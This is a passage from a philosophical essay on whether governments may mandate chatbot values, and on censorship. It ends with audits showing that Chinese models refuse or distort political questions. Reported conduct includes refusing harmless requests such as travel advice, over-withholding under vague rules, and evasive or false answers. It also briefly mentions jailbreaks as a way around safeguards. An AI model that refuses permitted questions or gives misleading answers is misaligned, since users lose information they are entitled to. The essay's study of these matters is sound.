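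*Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) defends the duty to obey that is supposed to follow. It argues that someone who disobeys a law that everyone had an equal say in making fails to respect the others as equals. If a developer ignores the imaginary parliament's law on equality before the law because she thinks it is misguided, she puts her own judgement above the votes of millions of people who have as much right to decide as she does. She therefore has a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether the law is wise.

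The argument also limits what a majority can do. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano derives democracy and liberal rights from the same principle, so a majority that violates those rights undermines its own claim to obedience. The rights include freedom of conscience, of association and of private pursuits (Ten 2011, *The Limits of Democratic Authority*). According to the University of Arizona's summary of *The Constitution of Equality*, democratic authority also weakens when some citizens form a persistent minority or lack a basic minimum. For example, a linguistic minority might lose every vote about how chatbots describe its history. Its members have an equal vote each time, but after the tenth defeat they can fairly doubt that they are being treated as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy, by Christiano and Sameer Bajaj, covers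 several rival accounts of these limits.

Few of the governments that mandate values for AI can make this argument. Russia holds elections, but the authorities keep serious opponents off the ballot. The American president won a competitive election, and he needs less justification because his order mostly concerns federal purchases. The parliaments with the best claim to decide, such as Denmark's, have so far not prescribed what every chatbot in the country must value.

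China's government says it is a different sort of democracy. Its 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works* describes a "whole-process people's democracy" in which people take part through elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight. Citizens vote directly for local congresses, which choose the deputies to higher ones. The paper also says that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic. The way China made its generative AI rules gives this account a little support, since the internet regulator invited public comments on the draft for about a month and the final version was milder.

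This isn't an equal say by Christiano's standard, because no citizen can organise a party to replace the people who read the comments, and the comments don't bind anyone. Beltoft and colleagues draw on the planner Sherry Arnstein's distinction between consulting citizens and giving them power over the result. Consultation has some value, but it doesn't give citizens that power. A Chinese official might reply that competitive elections are a Western standard. He would then need some other way for people to show that they reject the system, because an appeal to the people's own judgement means little if they can't safely give a negative one.

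### What a democratic justification has to prove

Suppose a government has free elections and a parliament that votes on a chatbot law. Steingrüber and Baum examine whether this would be enough. The most promising reason they find for letting the public, rather than moral experts, choose a model's values is that it prevents illegitimate coercion. Anyone who relies on this reason has to prove four things: that a model's values can coerce its users, that the coercion would be unjustified without a vote, that a vote can justify it, and that experts couldn't deal with the problem themselves. Steingrüber and Baum think each of these claims needs an argument.

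They compare a model's values to limits on a bank account to explain how such values could be coercive. A man who restricts what his partner can do with her account coerces her, even though he never touches her and it is the bank that blocks the transactions. But a model's values are coercive only where users can't easily switch to another model, as in their earlier example of the assistant that won't buy meat.

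This matters more for states than for companies, because a state can outlaw the alternatives. By this reasoning, China's mandate clearly needs a justification, while America's hardly does for private users. Whether Russia's does depends on how many chatbots without official status remain available.

The democratic argument began from uncertainty about morality, but if people are so uncertain, it is unclear how they can be sure that coercion is wrong unless somebody justifies it. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the uncertainty may be uneven, and that people can be fairly confident about coercion while they remain unsure about much else. That seems a good reply. It also helps the state in some cases, since almost everyone is equally confident that a chatbot shouldn't help a user poison his neighbour. A government that forbids such help hardly needs to rely on a procedure to justify the ban,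 though it does need one for contested values.

The procedure also needs a justification, because its rules already assume something contestable, such as equal votes. Citizens can't settle this with another vote, which would need rules too. Beltoft and colleagues face the same difficulty, since the authority to found a constitution can't exist before the founding. They trace this problem to the political theorist Jon Elster. They don't think it defeats their project, but they do think the people who design such a process must be honest about who they are and who gave them the job.

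An existing parliament is in a better position than a new citizens' panel, because people already live under its rules and know how to change them. This moves the problem back to the founding of the state without solving it. But a company's board and a panel of philosophers also rest on rules that nobody voted for. If that were enough to rule out authority, nobody could ever have the right to set a model's values for others. Christiano stops the regress with a moral claim, that people are equals and must be able to see that others treat them as equals. The democratic argument therefore rests on one contested value and uses it to settle the rest.

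*Living constitutions* at least partly answers Steingrüber and Baum's worry that universal agreement will be too thin to guide a model. Beltoft and colleagues would mark each provision of a national model's constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision keeps a minority version alongside the main one, with equal standing and a record of who proposed it. The proposer has to show that the disagreement survives informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Everyone could then see if the same group was always in the minority, a problem that Christiano worries about. On a contested provision, the model might present both views, treat the main one as its default, or refer the question to a human.

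They also tested the process in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held three quarters of the seats on the decision-making committee. In a real country, whoever appoints the committee decides whether that condition holds, so a ruling party that filled the seats could run every stage of the process and still get the text it wanted.

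The argument must still show that experts couldn't manage without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum doubt this, because a government could prevent coercion simply by using competition law to ensure that people can always choose among several AI systems with different values. It would then have less reason to impose its own values, since users who disliked one company's values could leave. They conclude that neither pure expert rule nor pure democracy may be enough, and favour a mixture of the two, with safeguards against monopoly and against AI systems all sharing the same values.

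### A people's right to run its own affairs

Governments without competitive elections tend to talk about sovereignty instead, as do many governments with them. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes states, especially in the Global South, that worry about their cultural identity and their dependence on a few large American companies. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to build Arabic language models. India's national AI programme, worth about 1.1 billion dollars, combines public investment in computing power with models that private firms build for Indian languages. The concern extends to richer countries. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French company Mistral, told the New York Times that French and American values differ "in subtle but important ways", as Gardels recounts.

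Most of these projects aren't mandates. When India pays for a model that speaks Hindi well, its citizens get another model to choose from and can still use the others. A state needs a further argument to justify requiring the models people already use to express certain values.

China's statements come closer to arguing that states have this authority. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, gives the state the task of improving "ethical norms for artificial intelligence" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*). The Initiative is about how countries should treat one another,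 and neither text explains why the state's norms should prevail over those of its own citizens.

The main weakness of the sovereignty argument is that a state's right against outside interference doesn't establish its right to rule inside its borders. Neighbours may have no right to break into a house to stop a father from reading his adult daughter's letters, but it doesn't follow that he may read them. Similarly, even if the United States has no right to force China to repeal its Measures, a user in Chengdu may still have a good complaint about them.

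Self-determination seems a better basis because it belongs to a people and not just to whoever governs them, but it requires a test for when a government represents its people. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, tried to provide one in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) without demanding that every country become a liberal democracy. He argued that liberal peoples should accept as equals certain non-liberal peoples that he called "decent". A decent people has no aggressive aims. Its legal system follows an idea of the common good, imposes real moral duties on everyone in the territory, and secures basic human rights, including enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of thought and religion. Its citizens don't have equal votes, but the government consults the groups they belong to. Members may dissent, and officials must give them a serious answer.

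Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other faiths may practise their religions freely. On his account, Kazanistan could probably require its public chatbots to speak respectfully of Islam and to explain the country's idea of the common good. It couldn't require them to deny that anyone objects, since officials have a duty to hear objections and answer them.

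China's imprisonment of people for peaceful dissent makes it hard to argue that the country meets Rawls's standard, which includes a duty to listen to dissent. A chatbot user also has no right to a reasoned answer from the officials who decide what "harmony" excludes. A defender can cite the month of consultation and the twelve core socialist values, which look like an idea of the common good. Rawls had another category, "benevolent absolutism", for societies that respect most human rights but deny their members a meaningful part in political decisions. He did not count these societies as well-ordered, and China may not respect human rights enough to be one.

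A decent people's authority over its own members is also less secure than it looks. Rawls was writing about the foreign policy of liberal peoples, and he gave them reasons to tolerate Kazanistan. Critics such as the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan reply that this toleration abandons the liberals who live there. A Kazanistani atheist who has to use the respectful chatbot can accept that Denmark shouldn't intervene and still ask why her own government may decide this for her. Her government can only answer that it consulted her group and gave its reasons. That is more than the second of the two imaginary governments could say about the protest, but it gives her less say than an equal vote would.

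### Doing better by following the state

A government might base its claim to authority on results rather than on elections or sovereignty. Joseph Raz gave the standard version of this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued, roughly, that an authority is legitimate for you if you are likely to act on the reasons that apply to you more successfully by following its directions than by relying on your own judgment. The authority serves you, and its directions should reflect those reasons.

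Drug safety is an easy case for this argument. Most people who ask a chatbot about the dose of a painkiller will do better if it follows the medicines agency than if it leaves them to weigh the trials themselves. A state could therefore require chatbots to follow official dosing guidance, even if it isn't a democracy. Raz noted that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she can judge at least as well without it.

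The pharmacologist example shows why this kind of authority is a poor fit for a general mandate. The authority varies from person to person and from topic to topic, while a mandate like China's applies to everybody and to almost everything. The authority also depends on reasons the citizen has. A ruling party's wish to stay in power is a reason for the party, but it counts for a citizen only if the party's rule is good for her, which is something she may want to ask the chatbot about. In later work Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Religion and politics are plausible examples, and most values in state mandates concern one or the other.

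Defenders of political meritocracy try to extend the argument to government as a whole. In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in China for many years, describes an ideal in which citizens elect local leaders, the middle levels of government try out policies, and the top leaders rise through examinations and a long record of performance. He thinks such leaders may govern better over the long term than politicians who must please badly informed voters every few years. He admits that they may abuse their power, that the hierarchy may become rigid, and that the system is difficult to justify to people outside the hierarchy.

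Even if the selection works, it tests some abilities better than others. A woman who has run two provinces well has shown that she understands roads, hospitals and budgets. Her record is much weaker evidence that she knows how citizens should feel about patriotism, and no evidence that she can judge fairly whether a chatbot should mention a protest against her. People can test the claim that such leaders produce good results only if they are free to learn about the bad ones, so censorship would prevent them from testing it.

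Defenders of democratic choice can also appeal to its results. Steingrüber and Baum discuss the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns votes on a question with a right answer. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, it is about 98 percent. Real voters rarely meet these conditions, and a mandate could make them less independent. If everyone gets their information from chatbots with the same state-approved views, voters will tend to make the same mistakes, and a larger electorate will be little more reliable than a small one. The theorem also applies to a panel of experts, so it gives no reason to prefer the public to experts. And it assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty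 that made a vote seem necessary.

Arguments from results are weakest for mandates to say something false. Kazeev and Phan distinguish these from mandates to leave something out, such as the European "right to be forgotten", which requires search engines to remove some results about a person. A developer can comply honestly with an omission rule by reading it narrowly and telling users that a legal limit affected the answer, where the law allows that. If a government requires a model to affirm a claim that its developer knows to be false, the developer cannot comply honestly and must either obey or leave the market. A user who relies on the false answer will usually reason worse than she would have alone, so the mandate fails Raz's test however competent the government is.

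### Private conversations

Even a government with the right to settle public questions may have no right to settle the private matters people bring to chatbots. People ask chatbots things they might not ask a friend. Someone may want help with a diary, or want to know whether it is normal to lose one's faith at forty.

The democratic argument supports restricting the state's authority here, because the rights that Ten lists include conscience and private pursuits. A majority should not decide what a machine may say to a doubting believer in her own home. Rawls also requires decent peoples to leave room for conscience, and Raz makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves. All three arguments therefore give weaker support to state authority over roughly the same matters of conscience and private life.

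Defenders of mandates can reply that a conversation with a chatbot isn't private in the way a diary is. The same model talks to millions of people, and together those conversations may affect an election. Gabriel supports part of this reply in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. He argues that when AI shapes a society's basic institutions, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. A chatbot that handles housing benefit claims should clearly meet such a standard.

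But Gabriel ties the standard to the contexts where a system is deployed, and a benefits office is a different context from a person's home even if both use the same model. Existing law often makes a similar distinction. It applies to private telephone calls that contain threats or fraud, but otherwise doesn't regulate the callers' opinions. By analogy, a legislature could forbid chatbots to help with a poisoning in any conversation, and could require a public school's tutoring program to teach equality before the law. It would have a much weaker case for making a chatbot defend that principle to a user at home who wanted the best arguments against it. Of the existing mandates, only China's applies to every public chatbot, and therefore to most private conversations with chatbots.

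### The limit at the border

People can use a model in countries where the laws that shaped it don't apply. A student in Nairobi, for example, can use a Chinese or American chatbot, or a local company's product built on a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. In either case, a foreign government's rules may have helped shape the answers she gets.

None of the arguments gives the government of an exporting country authority over a user abroad. She had no vote, so the appeal to equal say doesn't apply, whether the exporting country is a dictatorship or a model democracy. If the Danish parliament unanimously adopted a constitution for chatbots, it would bind nobody in Kenya. She isn't a member of the people whose self-determination the state invokes, and nobody consulted any group she belongs to. Raz's test could in principle give a foreign government authority over her, since it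 doesn't depend on citizenship, and a Kenyan may do well to trust the Danish medicines agency. But the foreign government would have to show, for each subject, that she does better by following it, and it knows less about her circumstances than her own government does.

Respect for sovereignty also limits the authority of states that export AI. China's Initiative says that suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they serve, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other states' affairs. By that principle, a Chinese model in Kenya should follow Kenyan law, and Chinese officials have no claim to decide what it tells Kenyans about Taiwan. Beltoft and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a democratic perspective. They argue that a national constitution that tried to settle conflicts between legal systems would claim an authority it lacks "over legal orders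 it does not govern". They would leave such provisions open and have the model obey the law that applies wherever someone uses it.

The limit is also a problem for the original argument. Steingrüber and Baum define democratic approaches as those that involve the people a system affects, for instance all of them, directly or indirectly. When a model has users in a hundred countries, no national electorate matches the group of people it affects. A national vote could at most authorise how the model behaves within that country.

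An exporter may answer that foreigners are free to use something else. If they are, the values in the model don't coerce them, and the lack of authority matters less. But the student in Nairobi may have little choice if the Chinese model is the only good one her school can afford. She may also not notice any influence. In the experiments in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants debated with an AI system they believed was either American or Chinese. They trusted it less in some respects when they thought it was foreign, but they changed their attitudes and conceded points at comparable rates in either case. Telling the student where a model comes from may therefore do little to protect her.

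*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States, as an exporter of AI models, could limit itself by having respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the models' specifications. The models would then refuse to help violate that sovereignty. This would also be a state mandate, but it would protect foreigners from the state that issued it. Foreigners would still have no say in its wording, and *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that people in the United States might find it fairly easy to get around.

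## The argument that mandates entrench censorship

A user who asks what happened in the square and gets no answer loses both a fact and information she needs to decide whether the government had the right to order the silence. The second loss is the more serious part of the charge that mandates entrench censorship, because arguments for a state's authority over its citizens usually assume that they can check something, such as whether their rulers still deserve their votes or whether official advice turns out well. A mandate that hides the information needed for that check undermines its own justification.

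Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls the need for such checks a "publicity requirement". Any reasonably competent member of a community must be able to find out whether the people who govern it have the right to do so and are using their power properly. In one of his examples, a town appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. A stranger then orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. She may be a constable, but you have no way to find out. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority.

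Lazar assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. If a government instead bases that right on sovereignty or good results, concealment harms its claim in a different way.

### What concealment does to each claim of authority

Censorship most threatens the legitimacy of a government that claims to rule by its citizens' votes. Lazar compares authorising a government to giving consent. If a surgeon hides the main risk of an operation, the patient's signature is weak evidence of consent. Similarly, if a government hides that police fired on a crowd, its re-election doesn't show that voters accept the shooting. Voters can withdraw their authorisation only if they learn of a reason to. Censorship also undermines the visible equality that Christiano requires, since a citizen can't see whether the police treat her side's marches like everyone else's if nobody may mention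 the marches.

The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn built a theory of free speech on this link in 1948. According to the Jack Miller Center's *Alexander Meiklejohn*, he was the first political theorist to base the defence of free speech entirely on democracy. His model was the town meeting, where the chair may limit how long people talk but may not keep a relevant view from the voters. Because the theory is about what voters hear, it applies to chatbots whether or not they have a right to speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes another part of the democratic argument, that the government is the people's servant. It follows that the government should not decide what the people may know.

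This objection does not apply to all secrets. A parliament can vote to keep troop movements secret during a war, since voters know that the secret exists, who keeps it, and whom to blame if it was a mistake. A ban on explaining how to make nerve gas hides nothing voters need to know. The damage also depends on what else people can read, so the order about the protest does much more harm if newspapers don't cover the protest either.

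The democratic argument for free speech also has little force against a government that rejects democracy. *Freedom of Speech and the Press, Public Discourse and Democratic Governance* points out that legal scholar Frederick Schauer's version assumes that the people are sovereign and actually control their government. An official who denies this can ignore the conclusion and appeal to national sovereignty.

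If the official means only that other states mustn't interfere, censorship at home doesn't weaken his case. Officials who also claim authority over their own citizens often say that the people accept their rule. This acceptance, which is what Abiri means by legitimacy, can last even when the state hides information, and can even grow because of it, so it matters where the acceptance comes from.

The philosopher Bernard Williams had a test for this that doesn't depend on democratic values. As Aytac (2022) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Williams thought a state owes each of its subjects a justification that makes sense in their own culture, so a Confucian or an Islamic one might do. But he added that their acceptance doesn't count if the state produced it with the same coercive power it needs to justify. A state that indoctrinates people through its own media can't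 cite their agreement, because the argument would be circular. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, frames the test as whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to the rulers' force.

Aytac thinks this test excludes too much. Some people accept a state partly because its power over others supports their sense of who they are. For example, a woman may be proud of her country because it gives her religion the grandest buildings and keeps other religions' buildings small. The state's power helped produce her acceptance, so Williams would discount it, although nobody has coerced or dominated her. Aytac would narrow the test to exclude only acceptance that depends on domination, including indoctrination. His objection is a good reason not to dismiss a Chinese citizen's approval of her government just because she grew up under it. She might well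 approve if she knew everything, but it is much harder to find out whether she would when the government hides the protest from her.

The argument from good results has a similar requirement. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which revised his theory, Raz wrote that a body can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets the conditions for being one (quoted in Placani 2021, *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*). Otherwise, a person who obeys the right body does so by luck. A patient can't repeat the drug trials behind official dosing advice, but she can find out whether the medicines agency has had to correct its advice before and what doctors in other countries recommend. If her chatbot has to hide the agency's mistakes, the advice may still be good, but she no longer has a reliable reason to think so.

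Placani doubts that anyone can meet Raz's requirement. She argues that people who do better by following a body's directions have reason to act as if it were legitimate, but not necessarily to believe that it is. They may also be unable to compare the value of a better result with the value of deciding for themselves. If she is right, honest governments and censors both fail the requirement. But her doubts don't affect the weaker claim that people judge an official body more accurately when it doesn't hide its record, and that claim is enough for critics of mandates.

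On Raz's account, a state's authority varies from topic to topic, so hiding facts about one topic needn't destroy its authority on others. Officials who hide a protest lose any claim to guide people's judgement of the police, but their advice on painkillers may be as trustworthy as before, as long as doctors remain free to criticise it.

### When the majority wants the silence

The objection is much weaker when voters know exactly what they are suppressing. Suppose nine in ten citizens belong to the same church and, after an open debate, forbid chatbots from presenting the other tenth's arguments against the church's doctrines. Nobody tricked the voters, and the ban hides nothing about the government.

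In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill assumed his readers already accepted that rulers with separate interests shouldn't decide what people may hear, so he asked about a government that silences opinions only when the public agrees. He denied that it had any right to do so, since "the best government has no more title to it than the worst". He thought the main loss falls on the people who would have listened. If the silenced opinion is true, they miss the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they miss the clearer understanding they would have gained by seeing what is wrong with it.

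Mill considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgements all the time, as when they levy taxes or go to war. He answered that we may act on an opinion when everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it, but that anyone who forbids the attack gives up this reason for confidence. He gave a similar answer to people who defend an official belief as useful rather than true, as a government might defend its account of "harmony". People can dispute a belief's usefulness as well as its truth, and they need to hear both sides of either dispute. He noted that even the Catholic Church listened to a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. A chatbot can argue against an official belief for anyone who asks, if the law allows it.

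Mill's argument is about silencing people, so it doesn't rule out a state expressing its own view. But it does seem to rule out laws that many democracies have. *Freedom of speech* (Jones, 1998) reports general agreement that speech needs some limits, and every state does limit it. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, and many other democracies ban incitement to racial hatred. *The liberal conception of free speech and its limits* (Reiff, 2024) argues that people who think regulating lies and hate speech infringes free speech misunderstand its role in a liberal society.

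China's rules for online content forbid denying the deeds of its heroes and martyrs. If Germany may stop a chatbot from denying the Holocaust, a Chinese official can fairly ask why China may not stop one from breaking this rule. The two laws differ in how much they keep from users. The German law has exceptions for teaching, research and reporting, so a chatbot may explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong. Users can also read about the law and the arguments for repealing it. The laws also differ in whom they protect from scrutiny. Germany forbids people to deny the crimes of a regime that fell in 1945, while many of China's official heroes belong to the history of the party that still rules, and their deeds are part of its case for ruling. Someone may therefore consistently accept the German law and object to the Chinese rule, though Mill would probably have objected to both.

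Democracies sometimes protect their officials too. Germany can punish some insults to politicians more severely than insults to other people, so a cautious developer might make a chatbot deferential to ministers. The objection applies to such a law even though an elected parliament passed it.

States also have real interests in keeping order and protecting children. A government may forbid chatbots to help plan arson, and it may keep a police team's position secret during a hostage-taking. Neither rule requires anyone to deny afterwards that the arson or hostage-taking happened. An age limit on pornography leaves adults free to read what they like and to criticise the limit. But governments can stretch these reasons. In 2013 Russia banned "propaganda" for non-traditional sexual relations aimed at minors, and in 2022 it extended the ban to propaganda aimed at adults. Protecting children can't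 justify the extension, since it restricts what adults can say to one another.

### Tools that work for any purpose

Engineers can enforce all of these rules with the same techniques. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe alignment methods as "purpose-agnostic tools". A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre or a political opinion. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because badly aligned chatbots can also do serious harm. As evidence, they cite reports of users who killed themselves.

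Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. But a ban deprives the country of a useful product. Alignment methods let officials remove only the answers they dislike and keep a chatbot that writes code and translates contracts, so as these methods improve, the country loses less usefulness when its government censors.

All alignment suppresses or changes some outputs, so Ball and Hackemann need to distinguish its use from its misuse. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of thought, expression and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. They also count it as misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

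The order about the protest counts as misuse under both criteria. Article 19 of the Declaration protects the freedom to seek and receive information, and the silence serves the officials who ordered it. The church's ban meets only the human rights criterion, because nine tenths of the population is too large a group to count as a few powerful actors.

Hate speech is much harder to classify. Article 19 protects expression, but Article 7 protects people against incitement to discrimination, and Article 29 permits legal limits that protect other people's rights or public order in a democratic society. Lawyers on both sides of a case about Holocaust denial could therefore cite the Declaration. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* that the Declaration's rights often conflict and need balancing, as when free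 expression threatens someone's privacy.

Samway and colleagues also tested how language models do this balancing. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, translated them into seven other languages, and scored the models' answers from 1 (strong rejection of the limit) to 5 (strong endorsement). Most models endorsed limits more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme case was GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. A developer who asks a model to apply the Declaration may therefore get an answer that depends on the language of the question.

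The criterion about private interests also leaves room for argument, because officials nearly always say that a restriction serves the public. Ball and Hackemann concede that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that anyone's assessment reflects their own background. Their criteria are meant to identify cases that are misuse even on the strictest definition. They do that well, but somebody still has to decide the contested cases. Independent courts and legislatures can do so in public, but without them, the government decides whether it has misused the mandate it wrote.

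### Vague rules and cautious companies

A mandate can also suppress more than the state intended. Suppose a company expects the penalty for an unlawful answer to cost it 10,000 times what it gains from a satisfied user. It does best to withhold every answer with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the rule. A rule against nerve gas recipes would lead it to withhold few answers, but a rule against "harming the nation's image" might lead it to withhold the answer to an ordinary question about air pollution.

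*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar effect for accuracy rules, which sound much more harmless. A company that fears penalties for inaccurate answers may tune its model towards "safer" ones and leave out dissenting or unusual views, even though nobody told it to. The paper argues this from incentives and does not measure the effect, but the argument is relevant to both the American duty of accuracy and objectivity and the Chinese rules. *Beyond Accuracy* also warns that without regulation, private companies would control the infrastructure of public debate.

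In China, companies may not be able to tell from the published text how much the regulator expects. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the regulator requires providers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse. The published minimums are 2,000 and 500. According to the same report, about half of the questions for refusal concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If the report is right, the regulator demands at least ten times the published minimums, and a company that follows only the text risks falling short.

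Defenders of such rules can reply that vague terms are common in law. Drivers have to take "reasonable care", and judges have worked out over the years what that means. This works because drivers can contest a decision and courts publish their reasons. A Chinese provider can contest a penalty, but it can't directly challenge the rule behind it. A precise rule would reduce guesswork, but officials may not want to publish a list of events that chatbots mustn't mention.

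Caution in one country can also affect users in others. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a company might apply the strictest government's rules to all its users, in "preemptive obedience", because tuning a separate model for each region costs too much. They cite Google, which once censored its search results to operate in China. But Google censored only its Chinese version, so the example shows that companies will comply to enter a large market without showing that they will extend the rules to everyone else. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their products separate, since American buyers are unlikely to want a model with Chinese restrictions.

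### Harder to notice than a banned book

When a government bans a book, the book still has a title and an author, and copies may survive abroad, so a reader who can't find it knows what to look for. A chatbot that leaves something out usually gives a fluent answer anyway, and the user can't tell from it what is missing.

Lazar gives three reasons why such systems are hard to understand. Companies keep the details secret, each product combines too many parts for one person to follow, and even experts can't fully explain what a model has learned. He also worries that a slight slant that hardly matters in one answer gives whoever controls it considerable power over public debate when it is repeated in millions of conversations. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes the related point that democratic legitimacy requires the public to understand and evaluate the reasoning behind decisions, which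 is difficult with systems this opaque.

How easily users notice censorship depends partly on where in the system engineers put it. Ball and Hackemann describe how Financial Times reporters watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The filter that did this was cheap and crude. Removing information from the training data costs far more, because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. But the model then can't produce that information unless someone supplies it later, and users see no half-written answer disappear. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

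Censorship of books can also be hard to see, because there is no banned title to point to when a frightened publisher rejects a manuscript. Chatbots are easier to test in one respect, since researchers can put thousands of questions to them and compare the answers, which they could never do with a newspaper editor. Users can also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Ball and Hackemann relay the libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, much like the software people use to get past internet blocks, but people look for jailbreaks only if they suspect that something is being restricted.

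The law could require chatbots to tell users when a legal limit has affected an answer. That would make restrictions much easier to notice and contest. It would do less for the user who asked about the square, because she would know that the government was hiding something but still couldn't judge what it had done there.

### The two chatbots again

A chatbot can follow the parliament's law on equality without hiding anything. If a user asks whether courts treat rich and poor defendants alike, it can report that defendants without a good lawyer go to prison more often, and that the present government cut legal aid. If it will also argue the other side and tell the user that the law shapes its answers, she has what she needs to judge the parliament.

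Now suppose the justice ministry interprets the law to mean that the chatbot must say the country's courts do treat everyone alike. The value hasn't changed, but the ministry is now using it to hide the courts' record, whereas the order about the protest hides the government's record from the start.

These cases differ in whether the state mandates a value or suppresses information about the authority. A state mandates a value when it requires a chatbot to take a position on what is good or right. It suppresses information about the authority when it keeps people from the facts and arguments they would use to judge whoever issued the mandate, or from learning that the mandate exists. A government can do one without the other. An equal vote may justify mandating a value, but it can't justify keeping voters from judging the people they elected.

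The line between the two is blurred because almost anything can reflect on a government, even the price of bread. A reasonable test is how much people need the information to judge their rulers, and whether anyone independent can see what the government withholds. Secrecy about wartime troop movements can pass this test if opposition members of parliament may inspect the information and the secrecy ends with the war. Permanent silence about a protest that police broke up clearly fails if no independent body can investigate it.

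A mandate that hides nothing may still be wrong because it compels speech. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire couldn't force a driver to display the state's motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) suggests a parallel between the motto requirement and a New York law that makes online platforms receive and answer complaints about hateful posts, since both can be seen as making someone affirm the state's moral judgements. The parallel is closer for a developer who has to train a chatbot to support equality. But a company has less of a conscience to violate than a driver does, and its objection is even weaker if it may tell users that the law requires the chatbot's answer.

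## What tests of models show about mandates and censorship

The censorship charge assumes that a model under a mandate withholds information from its users and that this changes their beliefs. Researchers have mostly tested the first assumption with audits, putting the same questions to several deployed models and comparing the answers. Most of these audits concern China. Nobody can yet audit a model with official status in Russia, because the government hasn't settled how to grant that status.

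### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton published the most detailed audit of refusals, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, in February 2026. They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition. They tested four models from China and five from the United States. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, for a total of 14,500 answers per model in each language.

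When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short answers for stock phrases, such as an apology followed by "I can only provide objective information". A long answer that changed the subject didn't count, so the figures probably understate how often the models avoided a question.

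The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals, and some of the answers were false. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to include that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American models' range, at about 8 percent.

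Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Others left out the main point. An answer about internet censorship praised the government for managing the internet lawfully but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. A few answers were made up, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This doesn't prove that anyone told the model to lie, since language models often make things up about people who rarely appear in their training data, and censors have removed most Chinese text about Liu.

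These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because Pan and Xu chose questions they expected to be censored. Someone who asks only about everyday topics may never see a refusal. But the restrictions can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Ruling out other explanations

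A Chinese model might differ from an American one even if China had no mandate. Its developer may have trained it on different text, designed it for customers with different tastes, or had less money and computing power. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways.

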